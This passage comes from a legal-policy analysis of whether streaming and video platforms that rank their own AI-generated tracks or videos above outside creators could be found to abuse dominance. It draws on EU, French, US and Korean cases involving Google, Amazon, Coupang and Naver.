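| Outside tracks that the software passed over, with their predicted appeal | Whether outsiders lost out before the ranking began |
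| Any weight the ranking gives to royalties or profit | Whether a track moved up because it was cheap |
| Saves, searches and repeat plays, kept apart from automatic plays | What people chose while they were paying attention |
| The service's own experiments | What it knew about the effects of steering |

With the service's cooperation, an auditor could also run an experiment much like Pandora's. For a random 1 percent of subscribers, the software would build playlists without any information about who owns a track or what it costs to play. If house tracks filled 12 of every 100 places on those playlists and 20 of every 100 on everyone else's, the extra eight would be due to ownership or cost. Finding no gap would be less conclusive, because the software could still favor house tracks indirectly. For example, it might have learned to favor tracks under three minutes when all of the service's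 own tracks are that short. The auditor would still need to check whether the house tracks on the test playlists did as well with listeners as the outside tracks beside them.

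## Would competition law treat it as an abuse of dominance?

Article 102, the EU treaty's ban on abuse of dominance, would not necessarily prohibit a streaming service from ranking its own tracks too high, even if an audit proved that it did. The service must be dominant, its conduct must depart from competition on the merits (winning by price, quality or innovation), and the conduct must be at least capable of shutting out rivals. The service could still try to justify its conduct if all three conditions were met. In a complaint about a service's own AI content, dominance would probably be hard to prove in music. It is easier to argue in online video, but nobody has yet documented the conduct there.

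### Dominance over the people who supply the content

To decide whether a company is dominant, a competition authority first defines the market by asking what people could use instead. A listener can switch from Spotify to Apple Music in an afternoon, but a harpist may not be able to replace her Spotify audience on another service.

France's competition authority, the Autorité de la concurrence, has studied this from the creator's side, though only for free video platforms. For its *Opinion 26-A-02* (2026), it surveyed 201 relatively well-known video creators between December 2024 and January 2025. The four key platforms it identified were YouTube, TikTok, Instagram and, mostly for gaming and live video, Twitch. Of the creators surveyed, 86 percent used Instagram, 86 percent TikTok, 81 percent YouTube and 38 percent Facebook, the next most popular. Ninety-eight percent called the major platforms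 essential to their work, and four in five described their bargaining power as low or very low.

The Autorité doubted that the presence of four large platforms meant healthy competition, because creators cannot easily substitute one for another. YouTube suits long, scripted videos and Twitch suits live ones, while TikTok and Instagram mainly carry short clips. More than 90 percent of the creators surveyed said that each platform requires different skills. Someone who makes forty-minute science documentaries for YouTube would have to learn to make short clips to succeed on TikTok, and her viewers might not follow her there. Of the creators surveyed, 56 percent said that only a small part of their audience followed them across all their platforms, and 59 percent said they could not easily rebuild their audience elsewhere.

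The Autorité therefore suggested that the main platforms may belong to separate markets from the creator's point of view. If a court agreed, YouTube might have few or no rivals in a market for hosting long videos, and its dominance would be fairly easy to prove. The Autorité did not reach that conclusion or declare any platform dominant. Some of its evidence also weighs against dominance. Creators with a main platform use 3.5 platforms on average, and several use TikTok and Instagram to advertise their YouTube videos. TikTok's rapid rise shows that a newcomer can still enter the market.

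French law also allows claims against platforms that are not dominant in the market as a whole. Article L. 420-2 of the Commercial Code prohibits abuse of economic dependence, which means exploiting a partner that has no equivalent alternative. The partner must still show that the conduct could affect competition more widely, so the loss of one creator's income would not be enough.

Music is different because a musician can release the same recording on every service at once. The harpist's distributor sends one file to Spotify, Apple Music, Deezer and the rest. Copyright also entitles her to payment, whereas the Autorité points out that no law obliges a video platform to share its advertising revenue. But most of her listeners probably pay for only one service. If Anna subscribes only to Spotify, the harpist can reach her only there. Economists call this a competitive bottleneck, in which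 listeners use one platform, suppliers use all of them, and each platform controls access to its own listeners.

How dominant Spotify looks therefore depends on how an authority draws the market.

| Possible market | Spotify's share | What the Commission's thresholds suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Paying music subscribers worldwide | About 32 percent at the end of 2024 | Dominance is generally unlikely |
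| Music streaming in Europe | 56 percent in 2024, according to Apple | Dominance is likely if the share has lasted |
| Access to Spotify's own listeners | 100 percent | Spotify is dominant by definition |

The worldwide figure compares Spotify's 263 million subscribers at the time with MIDiA Research's estimate of about 818 million in total. It is the least useful of the three, since competition authorities usually look at national or European markets. Apple published the European figure in March 2024, on the day the Commission fined it €1.8 billion after a complaint from Spotify, so Apple had a reason to present Spotify as powerful. A figure that includes free users may also overstate Spotify's power over subscribers, because Apple Music has no free tier.

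The narrowest market has a partial precedent, since EU telecom regulators have long treated each phone network as the only supplier of calls to its own customers. Applied to streaming, though, the same reasoning would make Deezer dominant with 9.1 million subscribers, along with almost any company that has loyal customers, so a court would probably resist it. The court would also have to consider the major labels, because Spotify needs Universal's catalogue and cannot easily ignore the company, even if it can ignore the harpist. The European figure would give a complainant a serious argument that Spotify is dominant, but the point is far from settled.

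### When favoring your own service becomes unlawful

In the leading EU case on self-preferencing, Google showed results from its own price comparison service at the top of its general search pages, in boxes with pictures. Rival comparison services could appear only as plain blue links, and Google's adjustment algorithms could push those links down the page but could not demote the boxes. In 2017 the Commission found that Google had abused its dominance in 13 countries and fined it €2.42 billion, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release *The Court of Justice upholds the fine of €2.4 billion* (2024).

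Google challenged the decision, but the EU's General Court upheld most of it, including the fine, in November 2021, according to the court's *The General Court largely dismisses Google's action* (2021). The court annulled one finding because the Commission had not proved even potential harm to rival general search engines. Google appealed to the Court of Justice, which dismissed the appeal in September 2024.

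The Court of Justice of the European Union (2024) found that Google's self-preferencing departed from competition on the merits because of the particular facts, and did not ban the practice in general. Newcomers could hardly enter general search, and Google was using its strength there to win in comparison shopping, where it was not dominant. Google also promoted its own service while demoting its rivals, and the Commission did not object to either practice on its own.

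Lawyers disagree about how far the Google Shopping ruling extends. The commentary *Discriminatory Leveraging Plus* argues that discrimination combined with potential exclusionary effects is a form of abuse in its own right, and that the ruling's conditions generally apply to other companies too. A note by the law firm ADVANT Beiten, *The implications of the GoogleShopping judgement*, puts more weight on the specific circumstances of Google's conduct. Both readings fit the judgment, so it is unclear whether it would cover a streaming service that favors its own AI-generated content.

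In calling Google's treatment of results discriminatory, the Court relied on the fact that it depended on where a result came from. A music service that boosts every track it owns also sorts by origin, while one that ranks slow piano above harp music for sleep sorts by content. Software that favors tracks with low royalties falls somewhere between, because it never checks who owns a track but has the same effect as sorting by origin if only the service's own tracks are cheap. The Court did not have to decide such a case, and a service accused of favoring its own AI content would very likely say that its software considered only cost.

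Promotion and demotion are also harder to separate on a playlist. If "Rain on Glass" takes one of the hundred places on Sleep, another track has to leave, but that is a result of the promotion, whereas Google's adjustment algorithms were a separate practice. A closer parallel would be a spam filter that keeps outsiders' AI tracks out of recommendations when listeners skip them or when they arrive in bulk, but exempts the service's own. The service would then be promoting its own tracks and shielding them from the demotion that rivals face, which is very similar to what Google did.

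### When a service removes the rival altogether

Google also argued that the Commission was in effect forcing it to open its boxes to competitors. Under *Bronner*, a 1998 judgment about a newspaper delivery network, a company must share infrastructure it built for its own business only if a refusal would probably eliminate all competition from the firm requesting access, the company has no objective reason to refuse, and no actual or potential substitute exists. The Court decided that Google could not rely on these conditions because competing services already had access to its results pages, and the dispute was about the terms of that access.

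The harpist is in the same position, because her music stays in the catalogue while the service drops it from playlists. The complaint of the sound recordist whose rain recordings Deezer deleted looks more like a refusal of access. Deezer could therefore argue that she has to meet the *Bronner* conditions, which she could hardly do while she can still upload to Spotify. It would be odd if deleting a rival's work were legally safer than ranking it lower. The Court of Justice reduced this problem in February 2025, in a case about Android Auto, Google's software for car screens. It held that a refusal can be abusive even if the platform is not indispensable, provided that the company developed it for outsiders to use as well. Streaming services are designed to be open to outsiders, so the recordist would have a reasonable chance of avoiding *Bronner*. She would still have to show that Deezer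 is dominant.

### Playlists and video feeds

In the Google case, the Commission relied on three circumstances surrounding the conduct: how much comparison services needed Google's traffic, how people use search results, and how hard it was to replace the visitors Google diverted.

A comparison service with more visitors became more useful and attracted more merchants, so one that lost visitors could enter a vicious circle and eventually close. Music can work the same way if a service's software recommends tracks that already have streams. If the harpist loses her place on Sleep this month, she could get fewer recommendations next month. In online video, the Autorité describes an "audience spiral", in which popular creators earn enough to finance more ambitious videos and so become more popular still. A creator the algorithm stops showing would presumably experience the reverse.

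People who search typically look at the first three to five results and assume that the most visible ones are the most relevant. Playlists and feeds leave users even less room to correct a bias, especially TikTok's "For You" page, where viewers often see people they do not follow. But a person searching for cheap running shoes loses money if the results hide the best offer, while a listener who wants rain and piano still gets it when a service substitutes its own track. The service could reasonably argue that it never misled its listeners, at least when its track is as good as the one it replaced.

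The Commission also found that Google supplied a large share of its rivals' visitors, and that text ads, mobile apps and social networks could not effectively replace them. How easily a musician could replace lost listeners depends on what share of her audience she loses. Suppose the harpist receives 100,000 streams a month on the service, 60,000 of them from Sleep, and another 100,000 on other services. Sleep then accounts for 30 percent of her listening, and she might replace some of it through concerts or short videos. An anonymous maker of rain recordings whose only audience is on Sleep almost certainly could not. Video makers would also usually find it hard to replace a lost feed, though those who promote their YouTube videos on TikTok and Instagram have some other sources of viewers.

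Overall, a video feed fits the Google case better than a playlist does. The feed is often the main way viewers find a creator, and the audience is hard to move to another platform. A playlist is one of several ways to reach listeners, and its importance varies widely among musicians.

### Proving effects

Article 102 covers potential effects, so an authority can act before musicians give up. In the Google case, the Commission found that visits from Google's general results pages to most competing comparison services had fallen, while visits to Google's own had risen. It inferred that rivals might go out of business, innovation might suffer, and consumers might have less access to the most relevant services. The Court accepted the traffic figures as tangible evidence of those risks. For a streaming service, the equivalent evidence would be a shift in listening from outside tracks to house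 tracks after the service changed its software or its instructions to editors.

A shift in streams would not by itself show that the platform's conduct caused it. The harpist's streams might have fallen because outsiders uploaded thousands of AI sleep tracks, or because people had switched to podcasts. The Commission may rely on a correlation if other evidence, such as the assessments of competitors and suppliers, supports the causal link. It does not always have to reconstruct what would have happened without the conduct, but the accused company may try to do so. Google presented an experiment in which it removed its boxes and traffic to rival services hardly changed. The Court held that such a test had to remove the demotions of rivals as well, because the two practices worked together. A streaming service's test would have the same flaw if it removed the service's own tracks from Sleep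 for a test group but kept filtering outsiders' tracks more strictly.

AI makes the question of efficiency much harder. Article 102 does not protect less efficient rivals, and the Court has said that competition on the merits may drive them out if consumers find them less attractive on price, choice, quality or innovation. A generated track is far cheaper to make than a pianist's recording, so a service could argue that musicians lose their places simply because they cost more.

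The cost saving would be a weak defense, because it benefits subscribers only if the service lowers its price or spends the money on something they value. Google wanted the Commission to test whether its conduct could shut out competitors as efficient as itself. The Court replied that this test is not compulsory and could not have produced reliable results in that market. In music, the outcome test might be a usable substitute, since it would give some evidence of whether house tracks hold their places because listeners like them.

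A dominant company can also defend conduct that harms competition by proving that the conduct brings larger benefits. Google said that its product boxes improved its search pages, but the General Court found that the improvements did not outweigh the harm. A streaming service would therefore need to do more than show that listeners enjoy its AI tracks. It would have to explain why listeners could not have had those tracks in a ranking that treated outside creators equally.

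### The French warning about AI content

The Autorité's opinion is the clearest official statement on platforms promoting their own AI content. The Autorité observed that platforms fully control their recommendation algorithms and may use them to maximize profit at the expense of free competition between videos. Such conduct could take many forms and would be hard to detect because the algorithms are complex and opaque.

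The Autorité said a platform might be tempted to give more prominence to videos that appeal to advertisers, or to widen the gap between paid promotion and ordinary videos so that more creators pay. It might also make videos with brand partnerships less visible, since a brand that pays a creator directly may buy fewer ads from the platform. French law requires creators to flag these partnerships, so the platform can easily find the videos.

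It then raised the possibility that a platform might favor videos made with its own creation tools, including generative AI tools, and in the longer term "proprietary content created entirely by generative AI". Either practice would give the favored videos a significant advantage and could reduce the variety of what people see. Favoring videos made with the platform's own tools would also make it harder for independent makers of editing or subtitling software to compete. Some platforms already offer generative AI tools, such as Google's Veo 3 video generator for YouTube Shorts, so this concern could arise well before a platform starts producing videos itself.

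In Recommendation 7, the Autorité reminded platforms that unfair use of recommendation algorithms or moderation may raise serious concerns under Article 102 and its French equivalent. It applied the warning to especially lucrative content and, in the longer term, to proprietary AI content.

The Autorité's opinion is advisory, and the Autorité had no power in that procedure to decide whether any practice was illegal. Only a formal case could do that, and the opinion would not bind the Autorité if it later brought one. The Autorité found no platform promoting its own AI videos, and it described French creators' use of generative AI as still at an early stage. Its analysis does not cover paid services such as Spotify Premium and Netflix.

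The opinion is still useful to a complainant because it shows that an enforcement authority regards the conduct as a possible abuse and knows what to look for. The Autorité's call for more transparent algorithms may matter more in practice. If the Autorité is right that such favoritism is hard to detect, a creator who has lost half her views cannot tell whether the platform favored its own videos or changed its algorithm for everyone, or whether viewers lost interest in hers.

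### The EU investigation into Google's AI

In December 2025 the European Commission opened an investigation into how Google uses other people's content for AI. Part of the investigation is about whether Google builds two search features on web publishers' work without paying them properly, and whether publishers can refuse without losing their place in Google Search. The features are AI Overviews, which are summaries that appear above the ordinary search results, and AI Mode, which answers questions like a chatbot.

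The other part concerns YouTube. Anyone who uploads a video must let Google use it for purposes that include training generative AI models. Google does not pay creators for that use, and YouTube's rules bar rival AI developers from training on the same videos. The Commission suspects that Google may be imposing unfair terms on creators and giving itself privileged access to their work.

These suspicions are mostly about inputs. Unfair terms harm the people who have to accept them, whereas the Google Shopping case was about shutting out competitors. Privileged access does concern competitors, but those competitors are companies such as OpenAI that might want the videos for training. The Commission has not accused YouTube of recommending its own AI videos over creators' work.

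AI Overviews come closer to self-preferencing. Google's software writes the summary, and Google places it above links to the publishers whose articles it draws on, a privileged position much like that of the shopping boxes. But the Commission could find the terms unfair without deciding whether the placement is. It has dealt with Google's ranking of its own services separately, in *Case DMA.100193* (2026), a July decision under the Digital Markets Act.

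The Commission was still gathering evidence for its investigation in the autumn of 2026. It sent news and media publishers a detailed questionnaire asking whether they planned to use an opt-out that Google had recently introduced, according to The News International's *EU antitrust regulators Quiz Publishers on Google's AI search opt-out* (2026). Their answers matter because an opt-out that no publisher can realistically use would do little to make the terms fairer. At the end of October, five French publishers' groups submitted evidence from the launch of AI Overviews in France on July 22, Rijo (2026) reported in *Google faces EU complaint from five French publisher groups over AI Overviews*. Fines can reach 10 percent of Google's worldwide annual revenue.

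Publishers are also turning to national competition authorities. *French media ask the competition watchdog to make Google pay* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in August that a French press association had asked France's competition authority, the Autorité de la concurrence, to make Google pay for AI Overviews. The request followed a July ruling against Meta.

A decision against Google on YouTube could still make its own AI videos more expensive to produce, by requiring Google to pay creators for training on their work or let them refuse. But each video might cost very little even then, since a company pays for training data once and can then generate as many videos as it likes.

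### Objections to using competition law

In the Google Shopping case, the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group that intervened on Google's side, argued that the Commission's decision lacked a clear legal test. It said this violated legal certainty, the principle that people should be able to know the rules in advance. The courts rejected this argument. The competition lawyer Pablo Ibáñez Colomo had raised a related worry in 2020, calling self-preferencing "yet another epithet in need of limiting principles". The term is broad enough to describe both a search engine pushing its rivals down the results and a supermarket putting its own cereal at eye level.

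The objection has some force for streaming. Suppose a service's lawyers have to advise whether 20 of its own tracks on a 100-track playlist are too many. The judgment sets no numerical threshold, only factors to consider: dependence, listeners' habits and alternative sources of streams. A cautious service might leave good tracks of its own off playlists, which would not help listeners. It could reduce the uncertainty, but not remove it, by testing playlists built without information about ownership or cost.

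Google also argued that improving a product is competition on the merits, and that forcing a company to treat rivals equally could discourage investment. The Court recognized that an order to share infrastructure interferes with freedom of contract and property rights, but it considered Google's case different because competitors already had access. By that standard, requiring a music service to rank its own tracks by the same method as everyone else's would be a fairly mild intervention, since the service could still make music and add it to playlists.

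Delay is a more serious practical weakness. The Commission began investigating Google's search results in 2010, decided the shopping case in 2017, and did not have a final judgment until 2024. A comparison website can try to survive for fourteen years on other income and then claim damages. Few ambient musicians could wait that long, and one musician's damages might not cover a lawyer's fees. Competition authorities can order a company to stop a practice while a case is pending, but they must show urgency and at least a likely infringement, which is difficult if only the platform has the data.

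Some people who are angry about AI music want competition law to solve problems it does not cover. It does not decide whether AI companies should have trained on musicians' recordings without permission, or whether a generated lullaby is worse for the culture than a human one. Article 102 would not apply to a small service that filled every playlist with its own AI music. These limits affect what a complainant can ask for, but they are no reason to ignore a dominant service that ranks its own tracks unfairly.

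### Why US law offers less

A musician in the United States would have a weaker case. Section 2 of the Sherman Act prohibits monopolization, which requires both monopoly power and conduct that excludes rivals. US courts usually expect a market share of around two thirds or more, so even the 56 percent that Apple attributed to Spotify in Europe would probably be too low.

US law also imposes no general duty to treat rivals equally. In a 2004 case about the phone company Verizon, the Supreme Court held that even a monopolist is mostly free to choose whom it deals with and on what terms. A narrow exception may apply if a company ends a profitable arrangement with a competitor and accepts a short-term loss to harm that competitor. A service that replaces the harpist with a cheaper track of its own saves money immediately, so the exception would be hard to use.

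Complaints about Google's ranking have gone differently in the United States for these reasons. The Federal Trade Commission closed its inquiry into search bias in 2013 because it decided that Google could plausibly justify its design changes as improvements. In 2023, before the government's search-monopoly case went to trial, the judge dismissed a claim by a group of states that Google had harmed specialized search sites by making them less visible. The states had not shown that this damaged competition in the markets at issue. Google later lost the case on other grounds, mainly its payments to be the default search engine on phones and browsers.

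Congress considered a bill, the American Innovation and Choice Online Act, that would have barred the largest platforms from favoring their own products in ways that materially harm competition. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it 16 to 6 in January 2022, but the full Senate never voted on it. Its sponsors reintroduced it in 2023, and that version also expired. Supporters saw it as a way to avoid proving monopolization from the beginning in every case. Opponents warned that platforms might remove useful features to avoid lawsuits.

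The closest US case involving a media platform is *Rumble v. Google*. Rumble, a video site that competes with YouTube, sued in January 2021. It alleged that Google rigged its search results to put YouTube videos above Rumble's and required phone makers to preinstall the YouTube app. A federal judge in California allowed the case to go ahead in 2022, but in May 2025 he ruled for Google because Rumble had missed the four-year deadline that generally applies to private antitrust claims. He did not decide whether ranking YouTube first was unlawful.

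Even a victory for Rumble would have only partly helped creators who fear platforms' own AI content. Rumble complained that Google favored its own video service, not videos it owned, since most YouTube videos belong to outsiders, who share the advertising revenue. Cases about the marketplaces Amazon, Coupang and Naver are closer to the creators' concern.

The four-year limit could be a serious obstacle for musicians. Pelly dates the start of Spotify's Perfect Fit Content program to 2017, but most musicians could not have known about it until she described it in December 2024. US courts can extend the deadline if a company concealed its conduct, and new harmful acts can start a new period. But a musician would have to prove either before a court considered how the service had ranked her music.

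## What do the house-brand cases decide?

Complaints about platforms' own AI content have almost no precedents, so lawyers will probably look to cases about online marketplaces. Amazon, Coupang (South Korea's largest online retailer) and Naver (South Korea's leading search company) all host outside sellers or services while running businesses that compete with them. Some of the goods they sell are house brands, product lines that the retailer owns. None of the main cases has yet ended in a final ruling that a platform broke the law by ranking its house brands first.

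| Case | Main accusation | Latest reported position |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon, European Union | Using outside sellers' private data, and biased choice of the featured offer | Settled in 2022, with commitments still in force |
| Amazon, Italy | Giving better visibility to sellers who used its delivery service | A court upheld the finding in 2025, and the fine is now €752.4 million |
| Amazon, United States | Keeping a monopoly, partly by punishing discounts elsewhere | Trial set for March 2027 |
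| Coupang, South Korea | Pushing its own goods up the search results, and staff reviews | Coupang's appeal was under way in August 2026 |
| Naver, shopping | Ranking sellers on its own marketplace above others | Supreme Court overturned the ruling against Naver; back in the lower court since April 2026 |
| Naver, video | Ranking videos from its own video service above rivals' | Supreme Court sided with Naver in November 2025 |

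### Sellers' data and the featured offer

Amazon can see every outside seller's orders. If a small firm's desk lamp sells well, Amazon could stock the same lamp or order a similar one from a factory, without the risk the small firm took that nobody would want it. The European Commission began investigating Amazon's use of such data in July 2019. In November 2020 it reached a preliminary view that Amazon was dominant in France and Germany in marketplace services for outside sellers, according to the European Commission's *Antitrust* (2022).

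The Commission also suspected bias in the Buy Box and Prime, two features that bring sellers most of their orders. The Buy Box is the panel on a product page that holds the purchase button. When several sellers offer the same product, Amazon's software decides whose offer goes there. Prime is Amazon's paid membership with fast delivery, and shoppers often look for its label.

Amazon settled with the European Commission in December 2022 by accepting legally binding commitments. *Commission antitrust decision obliges Amazon to give consumers more choice* (2022), a press release from the European consumer organization BEUC, lists the main ones. Amazon may not use non-public data about independent retailers to favor its own sales, must choose the Buy Box offer without bias, and must show shoppers a second offer. The data commitment lasts until late 2027. The Commission neither fined Amazon nor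 concluded that it had broken the law, so the settlement is more useful as a model for remedies than as a precedent on what is illegal.

The data remedy would suit a streaming service quite well, since the service could promise not to use outsiders' skip and save figures when deciding what music to generate. The second offer would be harder to copy. Amazon uses the Buy Box to choose between sellers of the same product, but a pianist's recording and a machine-generated one are different products, and a listener who is asleep can't compare them.

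### Amazon's delivery service in Italy

Italy's competition authority fined Amazon €1.128 billion in December 2021. The law firm Bird & Bird explains in *Amazon fined for over 1 billion euro for abuse of dominant position* that outside sellers had to pay for Amazon's storage and delivery service, Fulfilment by Amazon, to get a set of benefits that made them more visible and helped them sell more. Sellers who preferred another delivery company had to give up those benefits, which hurt Amazon's rivals in logistics.

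The authority found this to be an abuse of dominance under Article 102, and the administrative court for Lazio, the region around Rome, upheld that finding in September 2025. Reuters' *Italian court cuts 1.1-billion-euro antitrust fine on Amazon* (2025) reported that the judges objected only to a discretionary 50 percent increase in the fine, because the authority had not properly explained it. In January 2026 the authority reset the fine to about €752.4 million, according to heise's *Italy*.

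This case did not involve house brands, but it is a useful precedent for the French authority's worry that platforms might favor videos made with their own AI tools. A company selling rival editing software could argue that a dominant platform that did this was doing what Amazon did with deliveries. The company would not need to show that the platform owned any of the videos, so its complaint may be easier to bring than one about house AI content.

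### The US suit against Amazon

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and 17 states sued Amazon in September 2023. According to the trade magazine INVISION, they accuse Amazon of biasing its search results toward its own products, replacing ordinary results with advertisements, and burying sellers who offer lower prices on other sites. They also say Amazon made $1 billion in excess profit with an algorithm that identified products whose prices the company could raise without losing customers.

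The claim about Amazon's own products is a small part of the suit. The FTC argues that Amazon keeps its monopoly mainly by punishing discounts and pressing sellers to use its delivery service. In this theory, biased search results are one way Amazon then profits from the monopoly, because shoppers have few good alternatives. The FTC could therefore win without the judge deciding whether a monopolist may rank its own products first.

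Judge John Chun let the FTC's case against Amazon proceed in 2024 but dismissed some of the states' claims, according to Fortune (2024). He had planned the trial for October 2026, but it is now due to start on March 29, 2027, according to MLex's *US FTC-Amazon antitrust trial pushed back to March 2027* (2025). He will decide the case without a jury. In February 2026 the FTC asked him to assume that Amazon had used auto-deleting messages to hide the purpose of its pricing rules, according to Law360's *Federal Trade Commission et al v. Amazon.com Inc*.

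### Coupang's rankings and staff reviews

The case against Coupang is the closest to a pure house-brand dispute. In June 2024 the Korea Fair Trade Commission (KFTC), the country's competition regulator, accused it of rigging search results. By the KFTC's count, Coupang kept at least 64,250 products at the top between February 2019 and July 2023, including private labels and goods it had bought from other companies to resell, according to KED Global's *Coupang fined $102 mn for alleged search algorithm manipulation*. The KFTC also found that 2,297 employees had written 72,614 reviews of at least 7,342 private-label products, with an average rating of 4.8 stars, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Coupang Fined '140 Billion+α' for Manipulating Search Rankings to Promote Own Products*.

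The KFTC accused Coupang of deceiving customers, so it did not have to prove that Coupang was dominant. Korean law prohibits a company from luring a rival's customers by making its own goods look significantly better than they are. Coupang had told shoppers that its ranking reflected factors such as consumer preferences and sales. The KFTC said that Coupang had moved its own goods up because they were more profitable, according to Daum's *Coupang’s Rocket Delivery faces antitrust fine*.

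Coupang answered that a ranking is simply product placement. It said that supermarkets and convenience stores routinely put house brands in prominent places, and that private labels made up only 5 percent of its sales, The Asia Business Daily reported. But a supermarket doesn't tell customers that the cereal at eye level is the most popular one, which weakens the comparison. If Coupang had labeled its ranking "our own products first," the KFTC would have had a much weaker case.

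Prosecutors charged Coupang and its private-label subsidiary in May 2025 over a narrower set of facts than the KFTC's. They alleged 160,000 adjustments to the rankings of 51,300 products, with the base scores of Coupang's own goods raised by up to 1.5 times, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Prosecution Indicts Coupang for Manipulating PB Product Search Rankings*. Prosecutors dropped some of the algorithms the KFTC had reported because they could not prove that Coupang had deliberately moved only its own goods in a way that contradicted what it told consumers. They also declined to prosecute over the reviews, for lack of evidence that staff were made to write positive ones to influence rankings.

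The KFTC fined Coupang 162.8 billion won, about $109 million. Coupang appears to have paid and would get the money back if it won its appeal (The Asia Business Daily, *Coupang Readily Pays 162.8 Billion Won in Penalties*). A court suspended the order to change the algorithm, pending the verdict. The appeal was still under way in August 2026 (Financial News, 2026, *Coupang, Already Under Repeated KFTC Scrutiny, Faces Court Battle Over '7-Day Notice'*). At a hearing in June, the two sides argued over how to read a judgment about Naver (Lee, 2026, *Coupang, KFTC clash over ranking algorithms in latest appeal hearing*).

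### Naver's shopping results

Naver runs a marketplace for outside sellers, Smart Store, and a price-comparison service, Naver Shopping, that lists Smart Store products beside those from rival marketplaces. In October 2020 the KFTC decided that Naver had repeatedly changed its algorithm to favor Smart Store sellers. Joo reported in *Naver Prioritizes 'Own Shopping and Videos' via Artificial Search Algorithm* that Naver gave its own services a weighting of 1.5 and that its market share rose from 12.7 to 26.2 percent in three years. The KFTC fined Naver 26.6 billion won for abuse of dominance, unfair discrimination and deceiving customers.

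The Seoul High Court upheld the decision in 2022. The Supreme Court of Korea overturned that ruling in October 2025, in *2023두32709 시정명령및과징금납부명령취소* (2025). The justices agreed that Naver had treated sellers differently, but held that a platform has no legal duty to treat rivals equally merely because it is dominant. The KFTC had to prove both an intent to restrict competition and a concrete risk of effects such as higher prices, lower output, less innovation, fewer strong competitors or less diversity.

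The growth in Naver's market share did not prove such a risk. Rival marketplaces got relatively few of their orders through Naver Shopping and more from shoppers who visited them directly. Their sales kept rising, and strong newcomers had entered the market. The High Court should have asked whether Naver had grown because of the algorithm, because people liked its marketplace, or because online shopping was growing overall.

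The justices were also skeptical of the evidence of intent. Naver had changed its algorithm dozens of times, and the KFTC had based its case on five changes that helped Naver. The justices thought that looking only at those five could be misleading, since engineers improve search software by trial and error. The court also rejected the deception charge, partly because Naver had told shoppers which factors affected its default ranking and let them sort by price, date or number of reviews instead.

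Kim & Chang, the law firm that represented Naver, calls the judgment a landmark for self-preferencing. Its opponents also seem to consider it important, as Korean lawmakers and the KFTC together criticized the ruling and backed new platform legislation (MLex, *South Korean lawmakers rally behind platform bills after Supreme Court's Naver ruling*). The case returned to the Seoul High Court on April 30, 2026 (Lee, 2026, *Naver self-preferencing case resumes in South Korea after Supreme Court remand*).

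If other courts followed this reasoning, musicians would find it hard to win. The justices treated new entrants as a sign of healthy competition, but music services always have new entrants because anyone can upload a track. The number of ambient musicians could keep growing while almost none of them earned a living. The court's mention of diversity gives musicians a better argument, since a playlist of near-identical generated tracks could plausibly reduce diversity. Article 102 also does not require intent, so a European complainant would have less to prove.

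### Naver's video results

The second Naver case is the closest precedent for content. Naver's search engine showed free, advertising-funded videos from its own service, Naver TV, and from rivals such as GomTV and AfreecaTV. When Naver redesigned its video search in August 2017, it added an automatic ranking bonus for videos in Naver TV's "Theme" section, which lasted two years. The KFTC also accused Naver of telling its own video team how important keywords were while giving rivals distorted information about the new algorithm.

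The KFTC charged Naver with deceiving customers but not with abuse of dominance. The fine was small, and news reports put it at either 200 or 300 million won (at most about $200,000). The Seoul High Court canceled the fine in February 2023. It rejected the charge about information but agreed that the bonus had misled viewers. The Supreme Court of Korea threw out that finding too in *2023두38219 시정명령및과징금납부명령취소* (2025).

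The justices held that Naver could build its own judgments and business strategy into a search algorithm without announcing them. They also thought the bonus could have benefited viewers by rewarding quality, since Naver gave it only to Theme videos, which had passed an extra internal review. The KFTC had not shown that viewers took a higher position to mean a much better video, or that views of Naver's videos had risen sharply compared with views in general. Naver argued that people cared more about titles, thumbnails and content than about position. The court refused to rely on the European decision on Google Shopping because the market, the users and the law were different.

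Much of this judgment would favor a streaming service. The service could argue that its staff listen to every generated track before release, whereas nobody checks the thousands of tracks that outsiders upload each day. Under the Korean reasoning, that might justify a bonus, even if outsiders had no way to submit their tracks for the same review. Telling the house music team what the software rewards would also be safe, at least from a claim of deception. The High Court found that sharing information internally doesn't mislead viewers unless the company then uses it in a way that could, and the Supreme Court agreed.

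Some of the reasoning doesn't suit playlists and feeds, however, because users can't rely on titles and thumbnails to get past a bad ranking when the software picks the next item. Naver's shoppers could also re-sort their results, but someone listening to an automatic recommendation can't. Music researchers also have much better evidence that position matters than the KFTC had, including the jump in streams when a song is added to a large playlist.

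The case also differs from one about house AI content because Naver was promoting its video service, and the judgment does not depend on who made or owned the Theme videos. The court did not decide whether a dominant platform may favor its own videos, because the KFTC never made that charge. A regulator that wanted to test the question would first have to prove dominance and, in South Korea, then meet the demanding standard from the shopping case.

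### What carries over to AI content

The marketplace cases show how easily a platform can favor itself in a ranking it controls. According to the authorities, both Naver and Coupang multiplied scores for their own side by up to 1.5. A music service could do the same to "Rain on Glass," and nobody outside the company would see it. The KFTC found the multipliers because it could demand records that researchers never get. But a company can resist, as Coupang did in August 2026 when it refused to cooperate with a separate inspection and sued to cancel it, arguing that the KFTC should have given seven days' notice.

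The profit motive also carries over to streaming, where it can be stronger. Suppose a marketplace takes a 15 percent commission, or €6, on an outsider's €40 lamp. If it sells its own lamp for €30 after paying a factory €20, it makes €10, so steering a shopper toward its own lamp earns it €4 more. A streaming service that keeps the payout on its own tracks saves the whole royalty on each play, and it doesn't have to buy a new unit each time. If private labels made up 5 percent of listening on the imaginary service, the same as their share of Coupang's sales, the service would save €3.5 million a month.

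Outsiders' data would help a music service even more than it helps a retailer. The service records which tracks people save, skip and replay, and when. If the data showed that slow piano with rain did best after midnight, the service could generate a thousand versions, release them under invented names, keep the few that people save, and repeat the process the next day. A retailer copying a lamp, by contrast, has to find a factory and wait for a shipment. There is no published evidence that a streaming service has used its data this way. A ban modeled on Amazon's commitments would slow this practice but not stop it, because services could still use public play counts like Spotify's.

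### Where the comparison breaks down

Price is the biggest difference, and it strengthens the case against platforms. The shopper who buys the house lamp saves €10, which is the usual defense of private labels. A subscriber who hears "Rain on Glass" instead of the harpist still pays €10 a month, and benefits only if the service passes on its savings. A lamp maker who loses a good position can win back some shoppers by cutting the price, but the harpist can't, because her music already costs the listener nothing extra. At most, she can accept a lower royalty through a program such as Discovery Mode, if the service offers one, and the service keeps the savings.

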